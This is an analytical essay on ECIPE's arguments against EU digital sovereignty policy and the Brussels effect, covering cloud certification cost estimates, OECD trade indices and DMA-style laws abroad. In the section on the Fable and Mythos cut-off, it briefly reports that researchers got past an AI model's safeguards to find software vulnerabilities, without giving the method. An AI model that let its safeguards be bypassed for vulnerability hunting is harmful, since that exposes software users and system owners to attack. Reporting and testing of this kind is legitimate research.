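# ECIPE's critique of EU digital sovereignty and the Brussels effect

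## ECIPE and the two ideas it disputes

The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE) is a free-trade think tank in Brussels that works on trade policy and digital regulation. Its economists dispute two ideas in EU technology policy. Digital sovereignty is the aim of enabling the EU to act and choose independently in digital technology. The Brussels effect is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through market forces. ECIPE's economists argue that pursuing digital sovereignty raises costs without making Europe stronger, and that EU digital rules add to the conflicts between national laws when they spread abroad.

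### ECIPE's people, outlook and money

Fredrik Erixon, a Swedish economist, founded ECIPE in 2006 with Razeen Sally. Erixon had earlier been chief economist of Timbro, a free-market think tank in Stockholm. ECIPE is small. Its On Think Tanks directory entry, *European Centre on the International Political Economy*, lists 16 staff in 2025, against a Belgian average of 36, and names Matthias Bauer as ECIPE's leader. Three others who have written on EU digital policy for ECIPE appear on its staff list from about 2023: Oscar Guinea as senior economist, Vanika Sharma as economist and Dyuti Pandya as junior analyst. Much of the wider circle comes from trade diplomacy, including four former deputy heads of the World Trade Organization on the same list.

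ECIPE joined the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of organisations in contact with EU institutions, in October 2019. Its entry, which LobbyFacts reproduces in *European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE)*, describes its goal as "a thriving Europe in an open world". That goal reflects an economic belief, set out by Bauer and Erixon (2020) in *Europe's Quest for Technology Sovereignty*, that most of the gains from a new technology go to the places that adopt it, whoever invented it. If they are right, a German manufacturer that runs on an American cloud service benefits from the arrangement, and a policy that pushes it towards a weaker local service does harm. Much of the dispute over digital sovereignty is between people who hold this view and people who think the gains go mainly to the technology's owner, and who therefore see the same contract as dependence.

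ECIPE gets its funding mainly from public and private sources in Sweden, according to *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum, 2026), a study for the French government's planning office. Blum could identify two funders. On an index of funding diversity from 0 to 1, ECIPE scored 0.134, while the economics institute Bruegel, with 60 funders, scored 1. Blum used the think tanks' own annual reports and register entries, so the count omits any funders not listed there.

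ECIPE's Swedish core funding has no obvious bearing on cloud computing, but the sponsorship of individual studies does. In the first footnote of their 2020 paper, Bauer and Erixon acknowledge the support of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. The paper warns against European customers moving to European suppliers, a shift that would lose those companies business. ECIPE disclosed the support, but it does not appear in Blum's tally, which is based on 2024 funding.

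The best-documented complaint about ECIPE's independence concerns a different study. In that study, funded by Google and published in 2020, ECIPE estimated that new EU rules for large online platforms would cost the European economy about €85 billion and two million jobs. The Commission had not yet published its proposal for those rules, which became the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and set advance obligations for the largest platforms, or gatekeepers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, report in *The Lobby Network* (2021) that Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist of the Commission, analysed the study and called it "ridiculous". The groups listed ECIPE among 14 think tanks and policy groups with close ties to large technology companies, but were less critical of most of the others. They considered Bruegel's analysis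 of the DMA moderate, but thought ECIPE's study represented the industry's interests outright.

ECIPE replied to the groups' questions before they published, and Corporate Europe Observatory posted the full reply in its online summary, *The lobby network* (2021). The Dutch research group SOMO has since repeated the charge in *Innovation or irrelevance*, which also prints a defence from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank with technology sponsors. The foundation objected that its critics attack the funding to avoid the analysis. SOMO responds that each institute may sincerely believe its findings and still receive the money because those findings suit the donor.

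Both points can be true. Blum thinks funding tends to steer attention towards some questions and angles, but sees no strict causal link between funding and results. The most serious weakness of the 2020 estimate is that ECIPE calculated the cost of a proposal the Commission had not yet published, and readers can see this without knowing who the sponsor was. ECIPE's figures should be checked against public data before anyone relies on them, and its arguments should be judged on their merits.

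### Digital sovereignty

In international law, sovereignty means supreme authority within a territory and freedom from interference by other states. The EU uses the word more loosely in digital policy, and that use grew out of an older aim called strategic autonomy, the EU's wider ambition to depend less on other countries in trade, industry and security. The phrase entered EU documents through defence policy in the 2010s and later took on a broader meaning. Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker proclaimed "The Hour of European Sovereignty" in 2018, and Bauer and Erixon recall that talk of strategic autonomy was everywhere by the 2019 European election.

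The next Commission applied the idea to technology. Early in 2020 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, described technological sovereignty as Europe's capability to make its own choices, based on its own values and rules. In Bauer and Erixon's reading of that year's industrial and digital strategies, however, autonomy in the Commission's sense largely meant that policymakers keep the capacity to look after European firms and advance Europe's economic interests abroad.

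A later definition is more concrete. The European Commission's *Open but Not Powerless* (2025), a policy brief from its in-house research centre, defines digital sovereignty as the EU's capacity to exercise strategic independence in the digital domain, and includes in that domain the governance of data, control over infrastructure, and innovation. The brief divides the subject into four areas:

- regulation and international influence
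- infrastructure, software and data
- products and markets
- people's digital skills

It names semiconductors, cloud services and AI as the fields in which Europe should build its own strength, and it rejects equating sovereignty with isolation or protectionism. Von der Leyen's formula was about the freedom to choose. The 2025 version adds the chips and data centres that a government might think it needs before it can choose freely. The Commission's June 2026 package of proposals on cloud and AI takes the same approach.

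How much independence is enough, and from whom, remains open. Researchers at ETH Zurich call digital sovereignty "a highly ambiguous concept" in the Center for Security Studies' *Unpacking European Digital Sovereignty* (2026), and they advise policymakers to separate its normative, economic and geopolitical sides. Bauer and Erixon similarly distinguish four motives, which they label culture, control, competitiveness and cybersecurity. The distinction is useful because the motives call for different remedies. A privacy law may protect European values without increasing European software firms' sales. A subsidy for a European cloud provider may help that firm without making hospital networks harder to break into. When a politician defends one measure with all four motives, it is hard to say what would count as success.

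According to Bauer and Erixon, France and Germany were the main promoters of digital sovereignty before the pandemic, but for several smaller member states autonomy often means less dependence on the big European powers, including those two. In Tallinn or Lisbon, a rule that favours "European" technology can look like one that favours French and German companies.

ECIPE's Bauer and Erixon call technology sovereignty a useful ambition as long as Europe bases it on openness, and they concede that few politicians want full technological independence. Their stated position is close to the Commission's brief, but the two sides disagree about policy instruments. Bauer and Erixon consider subsidies for selected companies and special obligations for certain online business models to be disguised protectionism, while the Commission sees investment in European capacity as necessary for Europe to be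 able to choose.

### The Brussels effect

Whereas digital sovereignty concerns what Europe can do for itself, the Brussels effect is the influence of EU laws on the rest of the world. Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, set out the theory in a 2012 article and expanded it in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*. She compared it to the "California effect", which David Vogel had described in 1995. In that effect, a jurisdiction with strict standards, California above all, can raise standards elsewhere because companies find it economical to follow the stricter ones. Bradford claims that the EU raises standards worldwide in this way, acting alone and mostly without treaties or threats.

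The University of Luxembourg's *A Book review of Anu Bradford's "The Brussels Effect"* (2025) describes two forms of the effect. In the de facto form, companies choose to apply EU rules to their worldwide business, without foreign governments having to act. In the de jure form, other governments write similar rules into law. The de facto form often helps bring about the de jure one, because a multinational company that has paid to meet EU standards everywhere has a reason to lobby for the same standards at home, where rivals that sell nothing in Europe would otherwise avoid the cost.

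Bradford sets five conditions. The EU's 2016 law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is her best-known digital case and shows how each one works.

1. Market size. Leaving the EU must cost a company more than compliance does. For a large internet company, the loss of the EU's consumers would cost far more than a rewrite of its privacy practices.
2. Regulatory capacity. The EU needs the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to enforce them. Under the GDPR, national authorities can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.
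3. Stringent standards. The EU's rule has to be the strict one. A company that meets the strictest rule will usually satisfy the laxer ones as well, and the reverse does not hold.
4. Inelastic targets. The thing under regulation must not be able to move away. Capital can leave for a friendlier jurisdiction, but the GDPR protects people in the EU, and they stay where they are when a company moves its headquarters.
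5. Non-divisibility. It must be impractical, or too expensive, to run one version of the business for Europe and another for everywhere else. Data crosses borders constantly, and separate systems for separate groups of users cost money.

The Luxembourg review counts a little differently. It folds stringency into regulatory capacity and lists the absence of coercion as the fifth condition.

Apple is the usual example of the de facto form. It follows the GDPR's principle of "privacy by design", meaning its engineers build data protection into a product from the start, and it carries out the privacy assessments the law requires. Its single worldwide privacy policy also reflects the GDPR. For the de jure form, Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, points to California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020, both of which took inspiration from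 the EU.

Crum notes, however, that other countries were keen to match the GDPR so that data could keep flowing to and from the EU. The law creates that incentive by letting personal data move freely to a foreign country once the Commission has judged that country's protection adequate. This incentive for governments is different from a company's calculation about the cost of running two systems, and most EU digital laws offer foreign governments no comparable benefit. Although the GDPR is strong evidence that EU rules can spread, it is weaker evidence that the next law will spread in the same way.

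The Luxembourg reviewer, who admires the book, also warns scholars not to bend the criteria to find a Brussels effect where none exists, and cautions that the effect weakens when one of its conditions, especially market size, is not met. Bradford's condition of strictness is already somewhat difficult to apply to online speech, which China and Russia regulate far more harshly than the EU does, for their own purposes.

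### The AI Act as the next candidate

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, and sets its strictest duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, law enforcement and access to essential services. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties. The Act covers a company outside the EU if it puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or if people in the EU use what its system produces. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, to postpone them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.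 The Brussels Times article *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* describes the package as having delayed the Act.

EU institutions presented the law in Bradford's terms from the start. When the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, approved the Act in spring 2024, it announced that the law "can set a global standard" for AI regulation. Crum calls the tone self-congratulatory. In 2023, before the EU had settled the final text, Bradford had written that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". Whether other countries have copied the Act is disputed.

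### ECIPE's three arguments

ECIPE's first argument concerns industrial policy and dependence. Bauer and Erixon argue that publicly funded European alternatives would duplicate, at lower quality, foreign services that already work well, and that protectionist technology policy would hurt the EU's smaller open economies most. They would instead deepen the single market so that European companies can grow across borders before competing globally.

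Its second argument reverses Bradford's theory. ECIPE describes a signalling effect, in which EU laws prompt other governments to consider and adopt their own restrictions. Because those restrictions differ between countries, regulation becomes fragmented, and companies that trade across borders face different rules on the same matter and higher costs.

The third is about the United States. Bauer and Erixon argue that the EU cannot set global technology standards by itself, and that if the EU and the US pursue competing standards, neither will shape the digital economy. They want the EU and the US to write common rules with the other market democracies of the OECD.

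## The case against digital sovereignty as industrial policy

ECIPE argues that digital sovereignty is a vague goal and so invites protectionism. In its view, protectionism makes digital services more expensive or worse, which makes the firms that depend on them less productive, and small, open member states lose most. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and ECIPE's cost estimates are not always consistent.

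### From a vague goal to lost productivity

Without a settled view of what sovereignty requires, companies can invoke it to seek subsidies or limits on foreign competition. Bauer and Erixon saw this danger in 2020 and urged the EU to agree on a definition. Bauer was blunter in *The Impacts of EU Strategy Autonomy Policies*, a 2022 primer for member states. He called strategic autonomy "a political marketing instrument" and saw a "European Union First" impulse behind it: the assumption that European values are superior and that EU rules ought to differ from other countries' rules.

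Bauer and Erixon relied on the first months of the pandemic to support their claim that protected services would be worse. A few national and EU computer systems failed, while existing cloud, payment and streaming services, both European and foreign, kept working. They finished the paper in May 2020, so they had only a few months of evidence. The episode is fair evidence that governments struggle to build software quickly, but it is little help in judging whether an established European cloud company would serve its customers worse than Amazon does.

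Bauer supports the productivity step with estimates of the cost of the strategic autonomy agenda, which ECIPE commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. In Frontier's model, the policies work like a tax on trade with the rest of the world. EU exports fall by 0.5 to 1 percent, and prices in the EU rise by 0.2 to 0.8 percent. Trade inside the EU grows, but too little to make up the difference. The EU loses 0.08 to 0.15 percent of its GDP, or $12 billion to $22 billion a year.

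Those are static losses, which arise when work and capital move from efficient companies to less efficient ones. Frontier thinks the long-run loss, including slower innovation, could be three to five times as large, with income per head down by as much as 0.75 percent, but Bauer advises caution about such long-run modelling.

The agenda that Frontier costed is much wider than digital policy and includes, for example, the EU's carbon charge on imports. In these estimates, which ECIPE itself commissioned, about two thirds of the trade costs come from ordinary industrial policy, namely subsidies and public purchasing that favours European suppliers. Differences in digital rules, including laws such as the DMA, add less.

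Frontier found the loss to Ireland nearly four times as large as the loss to France, and Estonia's nearly twice Germany's. Bauer explains the difference by arguing that large companies, of which France and Germany have many, cope better with complex rules, and that some gain when the rules keep competitors out. Small businesses make up more of the economy in small member states. He also expects a policy like the EU's Chips Act, which subsidises semiconductor production, to send money mostly to incumbents in large member states.

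### What the trade figures measure

ECIPE's economists do not see high spending on American software as a sign of weakness. Bauer and Erixon cite a forecast that the EU's share of world GDP will fall to about 9 percent by 2050, and conclude that the EU therefore cannot become less dependent on foreign technology. In *Openness as Strength* (2024), Bauer, Pandya and du Roy go further and deny that Europe relies too heavily on American digital services.

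Their main evidence is UN trade data for 2021 on telecommunications, computer and information services. The EU exported $453.5 billion of these services and imported $228 billion. The authors say the imports came from the United States, but they put trade with the US at only $59.6 billion, and the export and import figures add up to the EU's trade with all partners, about $682 billion. The $228 billion must therefore be imports from the whole world. The EU still has a surplus, so the error does not weaken their argument. They also report that US companies supplied 30 percent of the imports in 2020.

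The EU does run deficits elsewhere, paying more than it earns for research, consulting and the use of intellectual property. The intellectual property payments go mainly to American owners. Bauer and colleagues see all these payments as buying the best inputs on the world market, which make European firms more productive.

All these figures measure the value of cross-border sales, and statisticians assign each sale to the country where the seller is resident. An American company's Irish subsidiary therefore counts as European, so its sales to Asia are EU exports and its sales to a French hospital are not imports from outside the EU. A surplus also adds up services that cannot replace each other. Ericsson's sales in Brazil, for example, do not make a ministry less dependent on the Microsoft server that stores its files.

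Market shares give a different impression. Meyers (2026) reports in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market. European companies' share has fallen from nearly 30 percent in 2017 to about half that now. Meyers, research director at the Brussels think tank CERRE, does not oppose open markets, and his numbers are compatible with ECIPE's, since a region can sell a great deal of technology and still buy one essential service from three foreign companies.

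### The weakness ECIPE concedes

ECIPE accepts that Europe's digital sector is too small. *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness* (Guinea and Sharma, 2025) compares how much digital services added to economic growth in the US and in 12 EU countries between 2000 and 2019. Excluding years with a negative contribution, the American figure was on average six times the European one. American and European workers produced about the same per hour in 1990, but Americans now produce nearly $15 an hour more.

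They blame low investment above all. From 1995 to 2020, investment in software, databases and other intangible assets, as a share of value added, was on average five percentage points higher in the US than in Europe. In the late 1990s, both economies devoted 4 to 5 percent of their non-residential capital investment to computers, cables and similar equipment. By 2015–2020, that share had risen by almost 16 points in the US and by 3 in Europe. Adoption within Europe also varies by firm size. In 2022, 30 percent of large firms made very intensive use of digital technology, but only 4 percent of small and medium-sized firms did.

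Guinea and Sharma also blame regulation, and count nearly 100 EU laws on technology. But the best-known of these laws cannot have caused much of the gap that opened between 2000 and 2019, because the GDPR took effect in 2018 and the DMA and the AI Act came later. These laws may be widening the gap now.

ECIPE's belief that most of the gains from a technology go to whoever adopts it is also in some tension with Guinea and Sharma's argument about the sixfold gap. The gap measures the output of companies that produce digital services, and they treat it as a drag on the whole European economy, partly because fewer successful digital firms means less research. If they are right, it matters where the producers are. ECIPE and the supporters of digital sovereignty then disagree mainly about how to get more producers in Europe. ECIPE wants open digital trade, easier access to capital and better rules,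 and would not reserve customers for European suppliers.

### The cost of a European-only cloud

ECIPE's most detailed estimate of the cost of such reserved markets concerns the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, drafted the scheme to give cloud services a common security label. *The Economic Impacts of the Proposed EUCS Exclusionary Requirements* (Bauer and Lamprecht, 2023) examined a draft that leaked in 2023. To earn the highest label under that draft, a provider had to have its headquarters in the EU, store and process data there, and be free of foreign control. Even a minority foreign investor with a veto would disqualify it. Supporters called these "immunity" requirements because they were meant to put data beyond the reach of foreign law.

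Although the label was voluntary, the Centre for European Reform (2023), a think tank, expected customers to hesitate to use services without the top one. It also noted that the Commission could make certification compulsory for sectors such as telecoms and energy. The draft let each government decide which uses needed the highest level, and France, whose national scheme was the model, wanted wide coverage. ECIPE's fear of a shortage had some basis, since by August 2023 the French authorities had certified only seven services under that scheme, from five companies, all French.

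Bauer and Lamprecht used a computable general equilibrium model, which represents an economy as linked markets, so a shortage in one changes prices and output in the others. They assumed a certain share of each industry would have to buy top-level services. They counted the cloud capacity Europe would lose when foreign providers dropped out, and the growth in capacity and productivity it would forgo. They ran the model for broad, medium and narrow coverage because nobody knew how governments would use their discretion. *EUCS*, a companion set of country tables, gives the full results (Bauer and Lamprecht, 2023).

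| Coverage | Annual loss of EU GDP after two years | Annual loss after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | €610 billion (3.9%) | €572 billion (3.6%) |
| Medium | €317 billion (2.0%) | €555 billion (3.5%) |
| Narrow | €29 billion (0.2%) | €537 billion (3.4%) |

The two-year column makes sense because losses rise with the share of the economy the requirements cover. The five-year column doesn't make sense, because coverage hardly affects the losses. Between year two and year five, the loss under narrow coverage grows almost nineteenfold, while the loss under broad coverage shrinks. Bauer and Lamprecht attribute the lasting damage to Europeans' inability to use innovations available elsewhere, but under narrow coverage most European companies could still buy from Amazon or Microsoft. The five-year figures seem to reflect an assumption about slower growth across the whole economy far more than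 the requirements themselves, so they should carry little weight.

Bauer and Lamprecht's estimates are also hard to reconcile with Frontier's, even though Frontier modeled higher trade costs and they modeled a loss of cloud capacity. Frontier put the short-run cost of the entire strategic autonomy agenda at no more than 0.15 percent of GDP. Bauer and Lamprecht's estimate for broad coverage under a single certification scheme is 26 times that.

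The country results only partly support the claim about small states. After two years of broad coverage, Cyprus loses 10.2 percent of GDP, Luxembourg 9.3 and Malta 8.5. But Lithuania, which is also small, loses only 2.4 percent, and France loses 4.2 percent, more than Estonia. With narrow coverage, Luxembourg and Malta gain. Heavy reliance on imported digital services, which Bauer and Lamprecht also mention, explains the pattern better than size does.

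CCIA Europe, part of the trade body that supported the 2020 paper, funded the study. Its forecast remains untested because governments could not agree on the scheme. In April 2025, *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025) still described the talks as deadlocked over the sovereignty requirements.

### The June 2026 package

The Commission addressed foreign control again in June 2026, in its Tech Sovereignty Package. The package promises support for chip and AI makers, but Meyers finds little new money in it. Its centrepiece is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the European Parliament and the member governments must approve before it becomes law.

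CADA would make each government assess the risk that a foreign power orders its cloud provider to stop service (the "kill switch") and the risk that foreign authorities read its data. The government would then assign each activity an assurance level. The lowest level requires the provider to process and store data in the EU. Higher levels require increasing independence from non-EU countries, but providers from "trusted" countries, probably including the US, could qualify for some of these levels. The Commission expects the rules to shut non-EU providers out of 1 to 10 percent of government cloud contracts.

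Several of ECIPE's earlier arguments apply here. Public purchasing preferences belong to the category that caused most of the cost in Frontier's model. In 2023, Bauer warned in *Building Resilience?* that immunity requirements would encourage ownership restrictions and data localisation, and he and Lamprecht argued that Europeans would be less secure without the global providers' ability to detect attacks. Meyers partly supports the concern about cost. For the most sensitive contracts, CADA would require that no foreign company or country control the development of any software component, and he doubts that European providers could promise this today without a great deal of work.

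ECIPE's argument about scale applies less well to CADA. In a press release for a study of the investment gap in cloud computing, ECIPE (2024) argued that catching up with American spending would take an exponentially rising share of the EU's GDP. That is a good objection to building a European rival to Amazon, but CADA does not attempt this. The sums involved are tiny by comparison. Meyers mentions a recent Commission purchase of sovereign cloud services worth €180 million, compared with at least €10.8 billion in agreements between member states and the large American providers. Of the EUCS scenarios, the one with narrow coverage is closest to CADA, and its cost after two years was 0.2 percent of GDP.

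ECIPE's preferred policy is to make it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. In *Breaking Barriers to Cloud Customer Choice*, a study commissioned by the Open Cloud Coalition, Bauer, Dugo and Pandya (2025) estimate that more choice and interoperability, along with other reforms, could bring gains of over €1.2 trillion. Easier switching would also reduce the disruption if a provider withdrew, as long as customers had an alternative.

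### The Fable and Mythos cut-off

The trade balance shows what Europe buys in a normal year, but not what would happen if a supplier stopped selling. Supporters of digital sovereignty worry mainly about that danger, and the US government gave them an example of it in June 2026.

On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Fable 5, an AI model for general use, and Mythos 5, which was built on the same system but had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it three days later to block access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security and gave no details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*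 (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed the danger and trained a new filter. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for what Fortune (2026) described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says these were US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

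Within days, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty," according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

The ban probably did little direct harm. The models were three days old, other good ones remained on sale, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. Meyers opens his article with the ban as a reminder of Europe's dependence but does not mention that it had ended a week earlier. CADA would not have helped much. It deals with government cloud contracts, its application to AI is unclear, and a European-owned data centre cannot run a model that its American maker has withdrawn.

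Even so, the episode weakens one part of ECIPE's case. Bauer and Erixon argue that resilience comes from having many sources of supply, and a European customer who loses access to Anthropic can usually turn to OpenAI. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, after a request from the US government. Suppliers under one government are all exposed to its decisions, so by Bauer and Erixon's own reasoning, Europe should want at least some capacity outside US jurisdiction.

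ECIPE's EUCS estimates can help to judge how much Europe should pay for insurance against an American cut-off of cloud services. Bauer and Lamprecht were in effect calculating what Europe would lose if foreign cloud services disappeared from much of its economy. The effect on a hospital would be much the same whether the EU or the US government removed the service, except that the US might do it overnight. Suppose that an American cut-off would cost 3.9 percent of GDP in a year, as in the broad scenario, and that narrow requirements costing 0.2 percent a year would prevent all of the damage. The requirements would be worth having if the chance of a cut-off in any given year were above about 5 percent. If they prevented only a tenth of the damage, the chance would have to be above about 50 percent.

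On these rough sums, the larger ECIPE's estimate of the harm from losing American services, the more Europe has to insure against. The value of that insurance depends heavily on what it covers. Meyers warns that protecting a small share of public contracts would still leave Europe open to enormous disruption.

### Richer or safer

Meyers argues that the Commission has not decided whether it wants Europe to be safer or richer. A government may reasonably pay more for a worse service to gain safety, as it does when it keeps a reserve power station, but if it wants growth, it has to show that European suppliers will eventually become good enough to make up for what their customers lose in the meantime. He thinks CADA leans towards safety, and he approves of its focus on public purchasing, which leaves most private companies free to buy the best technology they can find.

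He rates it poorly as a way of getting richer, for reasons close to ECIPE's. The reserved market is small. Governments may favour their own national providers, so no European company grows large. American companies, which already offer "sovereign" versions of their services, may find most of the assurance levels easier to meet than smaller European rivals.

ECIPE's criticism is strongest against this second aim. Its cost estimates, even the more credible ones, leave out any benefit from being harder to coerce, so they can't show whether a given amount of safety is worth its price. In 2020, Bauer and Erixon listed cybersecurity among the motives for sovereignty, but they mainly had in mind intrusion and data theft, which are different problems from a friendly government switching off a service.

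Meyers would rather reduce the danger by making other countries more dependent on Europe. He points out that every country relies on others for some technology, but Europe's dependence is one-sided, so a hostile US administration has little reason to fear its response. He wants the EU to build on its existing strengths and, like ECIPE, to make it easier for innovative firms to raise capital and expand across borders. The exporters that Bauer and colleagues list as proof of Europe's strength include ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines used to produce advanced semiconductors. Those machines are goods, so they do not appear in the services surplus, but they give Europe more bargaining power than most of its services exports do.

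## Why ECIPE says EU rules spread without becoming a global standard

Supporters of EU digital policy see EU laws as another source of bargaining power. Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation, counts the Brussels effect among Europe's core strengths in this field. ECIPE's economists agree that the laws have influence abroad, but think they make trade harder for everyone, including Europe. Independent research on platform laws supports part of their account, but ECIPE's own trade data give it little support, and the AI Act has so far had fewer imitators than the economists expected.

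### The signalling effect

*EU Autonomy, the Brussels Effect, and the Rise of Global Economic Protectionism* (Bauer and Pandya, 2024) describes a signalling effect in which other governments see the EU restrict a business practice, conclude that they can do the same, and adapt the details to their own politics. A company that sells in ten countries may then face ten different laws instead of the single EU standard that Bradford would expect.

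Bauer and Pandya say that many governments copy EU rules, but they doubt that this produces a common standard. That is how they can call the EU's influence on global regulation "alleged" and still blame it for a rise in protectionism. Laws passed because the EU passed one may differ so much that complying with one does little to help a company comply with the next. Kenya and Thailand, for example, both followed the GDPR on privacy, but governments that did so usually made changes of their own. Britain and India drew on the EU's approach to large platforms and its ideas of "fairness" and "contestability", but their rules differ greatly in detail.

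How much harm this does depends on what those governments would have done without the EU's example. The GDPR gave companies one more law to obey if Kenya would otherwise have had no privacy law, but if Kenya would have written one anyway, borrowing from the GDPR probably made its law more like other countries' laws. Bauer and Pandya acknowledge that some analysts think shared high standards help trade, but they do not estimate how different the laws would otherwise have been. They also count only the costs, though a privacy law that burdens exporters may still be worth having for the people it protects.

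ECIPE also complains that imitation spreads the EU's mistakes and leaves the world with fewer approaches to compare. The more closely a country copies an EU law, the more it contributes to this harm and the less it adds to fragmentation, so the same copy cannot do much of both.

### The OECD data

Bauer and Pandya's evidence comes from two OECD indices that score countries from 0 (open) to 1 (closed). The Services Trade Restrictiveness Index (STRI) covers 22 service sectors, and a separate index (DSTRI) covers digital services. Bauer and Pandya compared the scores at the start and end of two periods and counted how many had risen. The OECD has no data for five member states, so "EU" here means the other 22.

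| Share of scores that became more restrictive | All services, 2014–2018 | All services, 2018–2022 | Digital services, 2014–2018 | Digital services, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 31% | 80% | 86% | 5% |
| Rest of the OECD | 32% | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa) | 74% | 24% | 83% | 33% |
| Other countries | 10% | 8% | 15% | 22% |

The signalling effect is a claim about other countries, but the share fell in every group except the one where it jumped from 31 to 80 percent. Half of the BRICS scores became less restrictive in the second period. Bauer and Pandya themselves find no clear worldwide trend in services.

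The digital figures allow a better test, because nearly all the EU countries tightened their rules in the first period, which gave others time to follow in the second. Tightening became rarer in the rest of the OECD and the BRICS, though no country in these groups eased its digital rules in the second period. Tightening became more common only among the other countries, where, judging by the percentages, about three more countries out of roughly 40 tightened their rules than in the first period. This small rise is consistent with Bauer and Pandya's argument, because they expect the EU's example to matter most in developing economies.

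A bigger problem is that the method counts the direction of each change but ignores its size. Between 2018 and 2022, Belgium's score for freight forwarding rose by 0.003 and Russia's score for sound recording rose by 0.128, and each counts as one increase. Most of the EU increases were around 0.01. In cargo handling, ten member states had the same increase, 0.012. Switzerland's score, which is outside the EU count, also rose by 0.012, and France's fell by the same amount. The OECD builds the scores largely from yes-or-no questions about each country's rules, so the most likely explanation is that the answer to one question changed in all these places. If so, much of the jump to 80 percent may come from one small change that Bauer and Pandya counted again for every country and sector.

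The OECD also measures how much rules differ between each pair of countries, which is closer to what ECIPE means by fragmentation. In digital services, the share of EU pairs that grew further apart fell from 43.7 percent in the first period to 9.5 percent in the second. In the rest of the OECD, it fell from 33.3 to 24.2 percent, but no pair grew closer in the second period. Rules outside the EU were therefore still diverging, but more slowly. This is the best support for ECIPE in the data, although nothing connects the divergence to EU laws. Bauer and Pandya also treat unchanged scores as "complacency", which leaves few results that could count in the EU's favour.

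All of these figures end in 2022. Platforms had to comply with the DMA only from 2024, and the first parts of the AI Act applied in 2025, so evidence about those laws has to come from other sources.

### Copies of the Digital Markets Act

The spread of DMA-style laws is the best evidence for a signalling effect. In *The Global Race to Rein in Big Tech*, Jiravuttipong (2026) followed proposals in Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, South Africa and Australia through five stages, from first announcement to enforcement. Countries started work on similar laws while the EU was still drafting the DMA, although theories of how policies spread predict that governments wait to see whether a foreign law works before they copy it. With no results to judge, they could follow only the EU's decision to regulate, which is close to what ECIPE means by a signal.

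Jiravuttipong also found that governments changed the model a great deal. Richer countries such as Japan and Australia chose narrow rules for particular services, such as app stores, while developing countries chose broader laws. Some governments lowered the thresholds to cover smaller platforms, or added high penalties and wide discretion for officials. The DMA appealed to governments partly because no other detailed model existed. That matters for ECIPE's argument, because without the DMA these governments might have written laws with even less in common.

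Bauer, Pandya and Sharma (2025), in *EU Export of Regulatory Overreach*, argue that copying the DMA is riskier in India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia than in Europe. In traditional competition law, an authority investigates one company's conduct and must show that it caused harm. The DMA bans certain conduct in advance, based on broad ideas such as fairness, which gives officials more discretion over what counts as a breach. Where institutions are weak, officials may use that discretion to favour politically connected firms or take bribes. The brief cites Transparency International's corruption index, which ranks South Africa 82nd, India 96th and Brazil 107th.

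The brief's other main concern is that strict rules may deter investment by the foreign technology companies these countries still need to build digital infrastructure. South Africa's competition authority, for example, announced that if Amazon entered the country, it would face the same kind of obligations as the local market leader, Takealot. Amazon still opened its South African shop in May 2024.

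Most of the brief's evidence is country rankings and draft laws, because few of the laws had been in force long enough to have measurable effects. Some examples are also weak. Bauer and colleagues present the $12.4 million fine that Indonesia's antitrust agency imposed on Google over app store payments as part of the trend, but it came from an individual antitrust case, which is the method they recommend. The warning about discretion is more convincing, because Jiravuttipong, who does not share ECIPE's general hostility to such laws, also sees a risk of abusive enforcement.

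Brazil's first bill to regulate platforms, from 2022, would have covered those with annual revenue as low as R$70 million (about $14 million) and put the telecoms regulator in charge. Bauer and colleagues criticised both features. *The DMA's Brussels Effect Tested And Contested* (Cseres, 2025) reports that Brazil scrapped the bill after widespread criticism. A new bill, 4675/2025, draws on German, British and Japanese models and gives the powers to the competition authority.

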